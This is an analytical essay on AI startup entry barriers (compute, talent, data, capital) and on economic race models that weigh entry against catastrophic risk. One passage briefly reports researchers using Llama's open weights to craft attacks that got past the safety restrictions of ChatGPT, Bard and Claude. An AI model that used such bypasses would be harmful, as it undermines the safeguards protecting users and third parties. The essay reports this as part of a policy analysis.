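# Entry barriers for AI startups: safety good or safety risk?

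## What the question asks and which startups it concerns

An entry barrier is a cost or obstacle that a new firm must overcome to compete with established ones. In artificial intelligence, the main barriers are computing power, data, skilled staff and the capital to pay for them. These barriers are very high at the top of the market. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading general-purpose system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. A few months later, the Databricks co-founder Andy Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, put the full cost of training a new frontier model, one at the highest level of capability of its time, in the billions.

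Governments can lower these barriers, for instance by subsidising computing power or exempting small firms from some rules. People who take the dangers of AI equally seriously disagree about whether that would make society safer.

### Two opposing claims

Konwinski holds that concentration is itself a danger. He accepts that advanced systems could help people mount cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, but he objects to a handful of private companies deciding who may work at the frontier. He thinks safety comes from many capable people catching one another's errors. He proposes a research commons funded by public and philanthropic money, which is not quite the same as a wave of new companies.

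Wioletta Dziuda, a scholar at the University of Chicago, takes the opposite view. "The more firms you have, the riskier the race becomes," she said in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. She was describing a mathematical model of a race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. Her claim applies only if coming first brings an enormous reward. As an exception, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* that a cautious public entrant can sometimes improve matters.

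### Why the usual case for competition does not settle it

Economists ordinarily welcome new firms because they can reduce market concentration, the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market. In a concentrated market, customers have few alternatives, so sellers can charge more and improve their products less. A common measure of concentration is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share, so four equal firms score 4 × 25² = 2,500 and five equal firms score 2,000.

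But high concentration can be a sign of fierce competition, because few firms survive where rivals fight hard. Dennis Carlton (2005) makes this point in *Barriers to Entry*, drawing on work by John Sutton. The AI market looked rather like this in late 2024. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, described a market in which OpenAI led clearly in users and revenue, but each of the top four labs had released or updated its best model within the previous three months, at prices that by many accounts barely covered the cost of running them. When the leaders of a concentrated market race each other, what Konwinski fears and what Dziuda fears can both happen.

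The usual case for competition also weakens when a product hurts people who never bought it. An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on people other than the firm that causes it, such as factory smoke. Suppose a safety test costs a developer $10 million and would avert $100 million of expected harm, but would save the developer only $4 million in lawsuits and lost customers. If the developer considers only its own finances, it will skip the test to avoid losing $6 million, although society would gain $90 million. Another competitor may lower prices, but that doesn't help the people who bear the other $96 million of harm. In *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, an earlier version of their work, Vipra and Korinek (2023) argue that if AI models do enough harm to outsiders, a monopolist's smaller output could be the better outcome.

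Rivalry can make this worse. In a race to the bottom, rivals keep cutting safety effort because each fears losing to the others. Suppose one lab shortens its testing from twelve weeks to eight to launch first, a second lab cuts to six, and the first then matches it. Neither is ahead, and both test for half as long as before, though both might have preferred to stay at twelve. Not all rivalry leads to such a race. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, trace it to first-mover advantages, the lasting gains from releasing before others, and find it more likely when firms' technologies are similar. They also find the reverse problem, in which firms wait to learn from their rivals' experiments and too few enter.

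### What counts as a barrier

Economists have never agreed on what an entry barrier is. Joe Bain defined it in 1956 as an advantage that lets established sellers keep prices above the competitive level without attracting new firms. George Stigler defined it in 1968 as a cost of production that newcomers must bear and established firms do not. In *Barriers to Entry in Antitrust Analysis* (2004), McAfee and Mialon trace decades of contradictory court rulings to this disagreement. Bain counted heavy capital requirements as a barrier, but Stigler did not, provided that incumbents and newcomers have access to the same technology.

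Bain's and Stigler's definitions can classify the same safety rule differently. A law might require every developer of advanced models, whatever its size, to spend $20 million a year on outside testing. That is 0.2% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion and half of revenue for one that takes in $40 million. Under Bain's definition, the law is a barrier if it keeps small rivals out and so lets the large companies keep their prices high. Under Stigler's, it is not a barrier because every company pays, but it would become one if it exempted companies already in the market.

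Carlton retells an example of Stigler's that resembles a licensing scheme for AI. A government caps an industry at 100 firms and sells the licences on an open market. Any firm can buy a licence at the market price, so by Stigler's test there is no barrier to entry, even though a 101st firm cannot operate. Carlton thinks denying that this is a barrier misuses English, and he seems right.

A later definition, by Carl Christian von Weizsäcker in 1980, counts an extra cost to newcomers as a barrier only if it also distorts the use of resources from society's point of view. This has some appeal for safety rules, since a rule whose benefits exceeded its costs would not count as a barrier. But we would have to know whether a rule did good before we could say whether it was a barrier. The definition given at the start, any cost or obstacle that a new firm must overcome, covers both the price of chips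 and the testing law and leaves open whether either is bad. It also covers delay. McAfee and Mialon treat a cost that postpones entry as a barrier for the purposes of competition law, even if incumbents once paid it too, because customers pay higher prices in the meantime. In AI, a delay may be useful if testers and regulators use the time to make progress.

### Four kinds of startup

Lower entry barriers would help firms that have little in common. Many build products on other companies' models. An assistant for lawyers, for example, might pass each question to a model from OpenAI or Anthropic. These firms need engineers and customers but don't have to train their own models. However, they depend on the model provider. Vipra and Korinek point out that a provider can withdraw access at will and ruin every business built on its model.

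Other startups sell safety testing or security. According to AIAIAI.FYI's news feed *Startups*, Mint Security recently raised $35 million to protect businesses that use AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Access is a bigger obstacle than money for these startups, since a tester can do little with a model if the developer won't let it examine the model's internals.

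Other companies train their own models some way behind the frontier, either for a special purpose or as cheaper general-purpose models. Some, like the French company Mistral, publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Vipra and Korinek expected strong competition at this level but saw a tendency towards natural monopoly at the frontier. A developer can catch up cheaply by training its model on the outputs of a stronger one, a method called distillation.

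The last group of startups is aiming for the frontier. Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, co-founded Discovery Loop in August 2026 to build AI for machine learning, science and engineering. Dean (2026) announced in *Our Seed Round* that it had 43 staff and $1.2 billion by December. Rojas (2026) reports in *Mirendil raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch* that Mirendil, another new lab under a former Google DeepMind research leader, raised the $1 billion five months after a $200 million first round. Raising capital is evidently not much of a barrier for founders with such records, although at Konwinski's prices either sum might not pay for one frontier model. Google or its parent company, Alphabet, invested in both labs, so it is doubtful whether either is a fully independent rival.

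A firm can move from one group to another. OpenAI was mainly a research organisation before it began selling products to pay for its computing power, and a successful product company may decide to train its own models. A concession meant for one kind of startup can therefore benefit another.

### Three kinds of harm

In an accident, an AI system does damage that nobody intended, by fabricating information, writing faulty code or taking a wrong action before a person can step in. The extreme case is loss of control, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. In misuse, somebody intends the harm. The report lists scams, blackmail, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons, and says that criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations.

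Too much power in few hands is a different kind of harm, because it can arise without a malfunction or a criminal. It is not among the report's main categories, which are misuse, malfunctions and "systemic" risks such as job losses. Korinek and Vipra argue that if AI could do any mental work that people do, the market for it would be the whole economy, and a company that dominated that market would gain political and social power as well as revenue. They call this picture of AI's future role speculative, and much of the worry depends on it. A few model providers already have a milder form of this power, since they can decide which businesses get access and on what terms.

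### How the same entrant can help and harm

In 2023 OpenAI gave selected companies, including Stripe and Duolingo, early access to GPT-4. Easier entry for firms that build products would weaken a model developer's power to favor some companies, because newcomers could start on the same day and on the same terms. It could also make accidents larger. Vipra and Korinek warn that applications inherit the errors of the model they are built on, so many new firms building on one model would all inherit its flaws.

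New testing and security firms could reduce accidents but increase misuse. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which independent experts graded leading developers, found that companies' safety plans sometimes lack genuinely independent audits, which new testing firms could supply. But a program that finds weak points for a system's owner can also find them for an attacker. In one competition, an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that it is uncertain whether such tools will help defenders or attackers more.

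Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. This protects small businesses and universities from a supplier's whims and weakens the hold of the few large providers. It also raises worries about misuse, because the developer cannot recall a dangerous model and users can remove its safeguards fairly easily. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls the spread of these risks across borders irreversible. The damage can also reach other companies' products. Vipra and Korinek cite a case in which researchers used the published parameters of Meta's Llama model to devise attacks that got past the safety restrictions of ChatGPT, Bard and Claude. Meta is not a startup, but a small company's open-weight model could be used in the same way.

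The clearest example at the frontier is xAI, which Elon Musk founded in March 2023. Its Grok-2 model ranked among the top three 17 months later, and Korinek and Vipra took this as proof that anyone willing to spend enough could still challenge the leaders. Entry therefore put another owner at the frontier, which is some protection against a single company's dominance, though Musk's ownership may not spread power very widely. xAI's record on accident risk is worse. In July 2026 it received a failing grade in the Future of Life Institute's index, whose reviewers saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team. The grades reflect disclosure as well as care, since they draw on public documents and a company survey, and the best grade among the older labs was only a C+, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). One company is also weak evidence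 about newcomers in general.

### What would count as an answer

The question covers four kinds of startup and three kinds of harm, or twelve combinations. Answering it means determining, for each combination, whether easier entry raises the harm, lowers it, or has no discernible effect. Some will probably stay in the last group.

Each direction also needs a starting point, because adding a second frontier developer to compete with a lone leader is different from adding a seventh to six that are already racing. How the newcomer got in matters too, since the same company might behave quite differently depending on whether cheaper computing power or a lighter safety rule let it in.

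The twelve directions cannot be added into a total, because the chance of a catastrophic accident and the loss of a say in how one is governed have no common unit. Two people could agree on all twelve and still disagree about whether to help a new frontier lab, because one fears an accident more and the other fears a monopoly more.

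## The barriers to building AI models and what lowers each

Computing power is the most expensive barrier and the one governments have done the most to subsidise. Skilled staff, data and capital come next, though shortages of staff and data have as much to do with law as with money.

### Computing power

Developers train a model by running thousands of chips for weeks or months while software adjusts the model's parameters. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that the final training run of xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, cost $490 million. It calculated the cost in two ways, which gave the same median. The first multiplied the hours of chip time by about $2, the hourly rental price of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. The second added the cost of electricity to the share of the chips' purchase price that the run used up.

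The cost of the most expensive known training run has grown about tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023, to hundreds of millions of dollars by July 2026, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*. Costlier runs may exist, because labs seldom publish what they spend. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year, and at that rate a run like Grok 4's would cost about $2.6 billion by November 2026. That would fit Konwinski's "billions", but it is an extrapolation, and no run in Poleg's chart cost nearly that much.

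The final training run is also the smaller part of the cost of computing. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs of models it released. The rest went to experiments, artificially generated training data and models it never released, so a company that wants to lead also has to pay for ideas that fail.

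Training frontier models is getting more expensive, but any fixed amount of computation is getting cheaper. A dollar buys about 49% more chip performance each year, so repeating Grok 4's training run a year later would cost around $330 million. Firms willing to trail the leaders therefore face a much lower barrier than firms that want to join them.

Five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Stanford HAI (2026) finds that Nvidia supplies over 60% of that computing power and that one Taiwanese manufacturer makes most of the chips in American data centres.

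A developer can rent chips instead of owning them. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. The same estimates imply that the five largest frontier developers together used computing power equal to about 6.1 million H100s at the end of 2025, roughly a third of Stanford's world total of 17.1 million. A newcomer with money can rent some of the remaining capacity, but the companies that rent out chips may also compete with their customers. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes a warning in Anthropic's share prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft might serve their own AI products first when chips are short, and might learn about Anthropic's strategy from its orders. All three are also Anthropic's investors and customers. A startup with a far smaller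 order would presumably have less bargaining power.

Public computing programmes offer researchers and small firms free or cheap chip time. In the United States, the National Science Foundation opened a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in January 2024, to which companies and federal agencies contribute computing time. In 2025 Britain opened Isambard-AI, a £225 million machine in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips. The European Union has set up "AI factories" around its public supercomputers, and in February 2025 the European Commission announced "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, created a consortium to plan a public cluster called CalCompute and gave it until January 2027 to report.

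Isambard-AI is small for a frontier training run. At about $2 an hour, the $490 million cost of Grok 4's run pays for roughly 240 million hours on an H100. Isambard-AI's chips are about as fast as H100s, so the whole machine, running nothing else around the clock, would need about five years to repeat that run. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s and could in theory do it in a week. A European gigafactory would need about 100 days even if its chips were no faster than H100s. But a very large data centre takes about two years to build, and Epoch AI estimates that the computation used in frontier runs is growing fivefold a year.

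The same British machine, Isambard-AI, seems much more useful for a fast follower, a developer that reaches a given capability some months after the leaders and at lower cost. Moonshot, a Chinese company, released an open-weight model called Kimi K2.5 in January 2026. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 5.8 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer, or about one eighty-sixth of what Grok 4 took. Isambard-AI could do that much work in five to twelve weeks if it ran at 15% to 35% of its top speed, the range Denain and Wu assume for this kind of training. It is unclear whether a government would give one company a national machine for that long.

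Cloud companies also give startups credits to spend on their services. Amazon offered up to $1 million in credits to each startup in its generative AI accelerator in 2024. That would cover a lot of computing for a small product company, but it is 0.2% of the cost of Grok 4's final training run.

### Talent

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues estimated in 2024 that research staff, including their equity, accounted for 29% to 49% of the cost of developing several leading models, hardware for 47% to 67%, and energy for no more than 6%. Companies have since competed for the best-known researchers with very large pay offers. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, although a Meta executive replied that only a few senior people had received offers on that scale. A startup can't match such sums in cash, but it can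 offer a larger share of a company that might grow.

Non-compete clauses can also be a barrier, since they bar departing employees from joining or starting a rival for a set period. California has refused to enforce them since the nineteenth century, and the law professor Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that this helps explain why Silicon Valley outgrew the technology cluster around Boston. Anthropic's founders, for example, left OpenAI and set up a direct competitor in the same city. Other places are stricter. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had bound some staff in Britain to non-competes of up to a year. The US Federal Trade Commission tried to ban nearly all non-competes in 2024, but a federal court in Texas struck the rule down before it took effect, and the commission dropped its appeal in September 2025.

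Free movement also lets large firms take people from small ones. In 2025 Meta hired the chief executive of Safe Superintelligence, a lab barely a year old. Sometimes a large firm takes nearly the whole team. In September 2023 Vipra and Korinek listed Inflection AI among the leading developers of language models. Six months later Microsoft hired two of Inflection's founders and most of its staff, reportedly paying the company about $650 million, mainly for a licence to its technology. Britain's competition authority decided that this amounted to a merger, then cleared it. Google made a similar arrangement with Character.AI in 2024 for a reported $2.7 billion.

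These deals remove potential rivals, so merger authorities might lower the barrier by blocking some of the deals. But investors are more willing to back a risky lab if they expect a large company to buy them out when it struggles, so a strict ban could reduce the number of labs that start.

Visas matter because many AI researchers work outside the country where they were born. The H-1B, the main American work visa for skilled staff, has an annual cap and a lottery, and in September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 payment on many new applications. Meta could easily afford it, but a startup with $3 million in the bank would spend a thirtieth of its money on one hire before paying any salary. Exempting small firms or AI researchers would lower this barrier at little cost.

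### Data

Anyone can collect text from the public web, so the barrier is getting material that owners charge for or keep private. News Corp's 2024 licence with OpenAI was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years, and Reddit's deal with Google was reportedly worth $60 million a year.

Using material without permission can cost more. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. The judge had already ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use under American copyright law, but that downloading pirated copies to keep in a library was not. The settlement cost about as much as three Grok 4 training runs. A large company can absorb that, but a new one would probably go bankrupt, so legal uncertainty discourages entry.

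Text-and-data-mining exceptions reduce that uncertainty by letting people copy works for computer analysis without asking the owner. The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets research organisations do this, and everyone else too unless the owner has opted out. Japan's 2018 law is broader, while Britain's exception covers only non-commercial research. Opt-outs may favour incumbents, however, because a company that gathered its data before owners opted out may still have material that a newcomer can no longer copy.

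User feedback is harder to buy. When a programmer accepts or rejects a coding assistant's suggestion, the assistant's maker can treat that decision as a score and train the model to get higher scores. A company with more customers collects more of this feedback. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) describes training directly on it as a likely way for closed models to pull ahead of open-weight ones.

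Data portability, the right to move one's data from one company to another, is the usual remedy for this sort of advantage. EU data protection law gives people this right over personal data they have supplied to a service, in a form computers can read. But each user must ask separately, and the right doesn't cover what the developer has learned from them. A startup would have to persuade millions of people to transfer their chat histories, and probably few would bother.

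Careful selection can make up for much missing data. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, a model from a non-profit institute, matched Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, thanks to pruning, removing duplicates and choosing better text. The result covers only some benchmarks, but it suggests that skilled people can partly replace expensive data.

### Capital

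Money buys the other three, and spending at the frontier has grown quickly. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. A data centre that draws one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, needs $38 billion up front. Forlini reports that Anthropic has promised to spend between $542 billion and $567 billion on future computing and infrastructure.

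The financial risk of buying computing power is as much of an obstacle as the amount it costs. A developer must order it years before knowing how many customers it will have. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026), Amodei said that if the growth forecast behind those orders is off by a single year, "then you go bankrupt." An independent lab can't cover such a mistake with advertising profits, as a company like Google can, and a new lab also has no sales history to base a forecast on.

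Renting computing power lowers the barrier because it turns a huge purchase into a running cost, and suppliers sometimes lend the money as well. Forlini lists up to $42 billion in potential financing for Anthropic from the chip company Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth in frontier computing. That conclusion rests on Anthropic, which took in $11.6 billion in revenue in the second quarter of 2026, so we can infer little from it about a lab with no product.

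### Why the market has room for only a few firms

In 2023, Vipra and Korinek attributed the tendency towards natural monopoly at the frontier mainly to costs. Training a model is expensive and serving one more customer is cheap, so a developer's average cost per customer falls as it grows. Serving customers has since become a bigger expense. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its computing in 2025 about evenly between research and development and running its products. If a lab spends $5 billion on each and its customers double, its average cost per customer falls by a quarter, whereas it would halve if serving them were free. The largest firm still has an advantage, but a smaller one than Vipra and Korinek's account suggests.

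A textbook model due to the French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot gives a rough idea of how many firms can survive. Suppose that identical firms sell the same product, each decides how much to produce, and the price falls in a straight line as total output rises. Let a be the price at which nobody buys, b the drop in price for each extra unit sold, and c the cost of producing one more unit. With n firms in the market, each one produces (a − c)/(b(n + 1)) units and sells them at (a − c)/(n + 1) above cost. Multiplying the two gives each firm's profit before fixed costs:

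profit = S/(n + 1)², where S = (a − c)²/b

S measures the size of the market. Each firm also has to pay a fixed cost F, such as the cost of developing a model, however much it sells. New firms enter as long as they can earn at least F, so entry stops when S/(n + 1)² = F, which rearranges to

n + 1 = √(S/F)

Suppose S is 144 and F is 9. Then n + 1 is the square root of 16, which is 4, and the market holds three firms, each earning exactly the 9 it needs to cover F. A fourth firm would cut each firm's profit to 144/25, or 5.76, so it stays out. If F falls to 4, n + 1 rises to 6 and the market holds five firms.

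Because of the square root, F must drop from 9 to 5.76, a cut of 36%, before a fourth firm can enter. A subsidy that paid a fifth of every developer's fixed costs would raise the profits of the three existing firms without bringing in a fourth. Growth in demand has a similarly weak effect, because S would have to quadruple to make room for seven firms instead of three.

The model also takes F as given, whereas AI developers choose how much to spend on training. In the 1990s the economist John Sutton showed that when buyers reward quality, a bigger market can lead firms to spend more on quality instead of making room for more firms. If S and F both grow 3.5-fold in a year, the number of firms stays the same. Sutton's result fits AI fairly well so far. Interconnects counts four substantial providers of closed models and describes the market for open-weight models as far more crowded.

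Competition on price could leave room for even fewer labs. If customers saw no difference between two models, each developer would undercut the other until the price just covered the cost of serving the model, and neither would recover its training costs. Differences in the models' strengths and customer loyalty make this less likely. Cournot's formula is therefore more useful for showing how entry responds to costs than for forecasting how many labs will survive.

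### Cheap routes: open weights and distillation

A newcomer can skip most of the fixed cost by starting from another developer's work. The simplest way is fine-tuning, which means downloading an open-weight model and training it a little further on specialised data. Another is distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers. In 2023 Stanford researchers combined the two methods by training Meta's smallest LLaMA model on 52,000 examples that an OpenAI model had generated. The resulting system, Alpaca, cost them less than $600.

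Companies now do this on a much larger scale. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax, a Chinese developer, had extracted over 13 million exchanges from Anthropic's Claude models. If the average answer was 2,000 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write) and cost $15 per million tokens, the answers would have cost $390,000 in total. The length and price are only illustrative, but MiniMax spent $141 million in a year on computing for research and development, so the answers were probably a small part of its costs. Large providers generally forbid customers from using their models' outputs to build competing models, but this is hard to enforce when the requests look like ordinary use.

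Followers also save money because, once a leader has shown that a method works, they need not pay for the experiments that ruled out the alternatives. Denain and Wu reasoned that followers should then spend a larger share of their research computing on final training runs. MiniMax spent 22.6%, compared with OpenAI's 9.6%, but Z.ai, another Chinese follower, spent only 12.3%. Excluding its video models, MiniMax's share also falls to about 12%, so the data from these three companies are largely inconclusive. It is also unclear how much of China's progress came from distillation, and Quartz notes that the American labs accusing DeepSeek and others of copying have not published evidence on this.

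The best open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by roughly three to four months. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, the lag has averaged four months since January 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses a different index and measures how much earlier a closed model had reached the same score as each open-weight model that set a new record. By that measure, the lag peaked at 9.8 months in December 2024 and has since narrowed to between 2 and 3.5 months. Individual models can be further behind. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out in April 2026 and scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier.

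Both measures compare release dates, so they understate the gap if leading labs hold back finished models longer than followers do. Distillation is also limited because a follower needs a stronger model to copy.

### New labs since 2023

Investors have funded several startups trying to reach the frontier besides Discovery Loop and Mirendil. Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, had raised $3 billion by April 2025. Thinking Machines Lab, led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised $2 billion in July 2025, less than six months after its launch. Reflection AI, founded in 2024, raised $2 billion in October 2025 to build open-weight models.

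xAI is the clearest success. It raised $20 billion in January 2026, shortly before SpaceX took it over, and the combined business now operates as SpaceXAI. It is also the only company founded since 2023 among the five frontier developers in Epoch AI's survey of computing power, where it came fifth, with the equivalent of 615,000 H100s against OpenAI's 1.7 million. It owns Colossus 2 and has begun renting out capacity to Anthropic and Google, so a newcomer has become a supplier to the companies it set out to challenge.

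xAI's models have used a lot of computation for what they can do. Epoch AI estimates, in figures it labels speculative, that Grok 4 took more than seven times as much computation to train as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was released a month later. Grok 4 scored 147 on the index, and GPT-5 scored 150. The uncertainty ranges overlap, but xAI plainly did not get seven times the result. A company with enough capital can buy computing power quickly, but learning to use it well takes longer.

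DeepSeek, which a Chinese hedge fund set up in 2023, came close to the frontier with far less. The United Nations University summarises Stanford's finding that in March 2026 DeepSeek and xAI were within 25 Elo points of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba on Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. With a 25-point gap, voters prefer the stronger model about 54% of the time. The models may differ more on difficult work than on the everyday questions people vote on.

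The labs that started later are much further behind. Ineffable Intelligence, founded by former Google DeepMind researcher David Silver, has signed one computing deal, with Google Cloud. FutureSearch forecasts that Ineffable will have about 0.12 gigawatts of computing power in 2028, a sixteenth of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025, and estimates a 25% chance, approximately, that a larger company will buy it for its team.

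## What race models predict when one more developer enters

Cournot's formula gives the number of firms a market can hold, but not how carefully they work. Economists study that with race models, in which each firm trades speed against safety, the firm that gets ahead wins a prize, and a disaster harms all of them. They then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no firm could gain by changing only its own.

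Cutting safety work raises a firm's chance of winning the race, but also the chance of a disaster. Because much of the harm would fall on others, each firm cuts more than it would if the firms decided together. A newcomer gives every firm another rival to beat, but it also makes each firm less likely to win, which lowers the reward for rushing.

### Racing to be first with a safe enough system

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents an early race model. Each team has a randomly drawn capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and picks a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the AI first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI avoids disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one. When μ is large, capability mostly decides the race, and cutting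 safety does little to improve a team's chance of winning. The model also includes enmity, e, which runs from 0, when a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If μ is 1 and a team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01, however many teams there are. The cost is a disaster that becomes 0.01 more likely, but only in the cases where the team would have won anyway. With n equal teams that is one case in n, so the cost of a cut shrinks as teams join while the gain does not. Balancing the two gives

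probability of disaster = 1 − μ/(en)

as long as μ is below en, and no risk otherwise. With μ and e both at 1, the probability is 50% for two teams, 67% for three and 75% for four.

Extra teams also add danger when everyone's capability is public. The leader then only has to deter the runner-up from cutting corners to overtake it. If the leader is ahead by a gap Δ, the runner-up can win only by setting its safety Δ below the leader's. That stops being worthwhile once the leader lowers its own safety to Δ/e, so a leader with a small gap takes large risks. Extra teams make a small gap more likely.

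The result can reverse when each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then skimp on safety, and a weak team is unlikely to win a crowded race. With e at 0.5 and μ at 1, going from two teams to five raises the probability of disaster from 56% to 72%. With μ at 5, the same change lowers it from 3.0% to 1.3%. Armstrong and his colleagues conclude that encouraging teams to merge is usually the better policy. That seems right if skimping on safety makes a team much faster, but nobody has a good measure of μ for AI, and their model leaves out any danger from teams that lose.

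### When the most reckless firm sets the risk

Mattias Polborn, one of Dziuda's co-authors, models the disaster differently in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025). He recalls that physicists in 1942 feared an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Whether it could was a fixed fact that nobody knew. In his model, each firm decides how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but if any firm goes past an unknown limit, every firm suffers the catastrophe.

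The danger therefore depends only on the firm with the loosest restrictions. A firm that is stricter than a rival gives up some chance of winning without making anyone safer, so it loosens its restrictions to match that rival's. All firms end up at the level set by the firm that most wants to win, even if most of them are cautious.

Polborn uses p to measure how much a firm wants to win. It is the value of winning on a scale where a catastrophe is worth −1 to the firm and surviving without winning is worth 0. Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, at first thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to run any risk of ending mankind, which corresponds to a p of zero.

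The effect of another firm follows from a small calculation. Suppose that each firm's chance of winning is its looseness divided by the total looseness of all firms. (Polborn raises looseness to a power, the contest exponent, which is 1 here.) With N equal firms, a firm that loosens its restrictions by 1% raises its chance of winning by (N − 1)/N² percentage points. That is 0.25 points for two firms, 0.22 for three and 0.19 for four, and multiplying by p turns it into a gain. A catastrophe would cost the firm 1 plus the prize it could expect to win, p/N. Dividing the gain by this loss gives the pressure to loosen:

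pressure = p(N − 1)/(N(N + p))

The firms stop loosening their safety standards when loosening them by another 1% would reduce the probability of survival by a percentage equal to the pressure. If risk rises in proportion to looseness, the probability of catastrophe is the pressure divided by one plus the pressure.

| Firms | Pressure, p = 0.2 | Catastrophe, p = 0.2 | Pressure, p = 3 | Catastrophe, p = 3 |
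|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.045 | 4.3% | 0.30 | 23.1% |
| 3 | 0.042 | 4.0% | 0.33 | 25.0% |
| 4 | 0.036 | 3.4% | 0.32 | 24.3% |

A lone developer faces no competitive pressure because it wins whatever it does, so a second firm always adds danger. The effect of further firms depends on p, the size of the prize relative to the loss. When p is small, each further firm reduces the danger, because loosening safety becomes less and less likely to win a firm the prize. Polborn proves that two firms are the most dangerous number whenever p is at most 1. His proof does not cover a p of 3, where the danger peaks at three firms.

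A firm with a p of 1 would accept a coin toss between the prize and the catastrophe. Few people would take that bet if the catastrophe were human extinction. But Polborn also allows milder readings, such as severe disruption of society. If the catastrophe only shut down the industry, a startup with little to lose might well have a p above 1.

So the type of entrant can matter more than the number of firms. With two firms that each have a p of 0.2, the risk is 4.3%. Adding a third firm with the same p lowers the risk to 4.0%, but adding one with a p of 1 raises it to 14.3%, because the two cautious firms loosen their restrictions to keep up.

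Polborn's result also assumes that firms settle on the safest equilibrium available. Complete recklessness is always an equilibrium too, because no firm gains by holding back if it expects the others to drop all restrictions. Coordinating on the safest equilibrium may be harder with more firms, and his formula for N doesn't account for this.

### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, each firm divides a limited stock of resources, such as money or chips, between speed and safety. Resources put into speed raise the firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and resources put into safety reduce the risk of "doom" if it does. When the industry's total resources stay fixed but are split among more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and the risk of doom on arrival is higher.

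They also find a critical market size, above which firms race even though they expect to lose from AGI. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose AGI brings a 10% risk of doom, the winner gains 100 if all goes well, and doom costs every firm 200. Each of n equal firms then expects a gain of 90/n − 20 when AGI arrives. That is 2.5 with four firms and −2 with five, so the critical size lies between four and five. In their model, entry also raises the risk of doom, which lowers the critical size. If a fourth firm raised the risk to 12%, its expected gain would be −2.

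The fifth firm races anyway because, if it dropped out while the others carried on, it would still bear the expected loss of 20 but have no chance at the prize. Dziuda gave this explanation to UChicago Harris (2026), her university's public policy school: "Because other firms are racing." *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls such conditions the "suicide region".

When every firm gets more resources, AGI arrives sooner, and the risk of doom on arrival falls if the race is below the critical size but rises if it is above. This is likely because extra resources change how much firms value the race continuing. Below the critical size, firms expect to gain from AGI. Extra resources bring that gain closer, so a firm loses less by not finishing first today and can put some of the extra into safety. Above the critical size, all firms expect to lose from AGI. Extra resources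 bring that loss closer, so waiting becomes less attractive and each firm has more reason to finish first.

Cheaper computing power could therefore make a market safer if it has three developers but more dangerous if it has ten. Dziuda suggested limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they can pursue both safety and capability. This would greatly benefit the incumbents, and the model doesn't account for what they might do with the resulting power.

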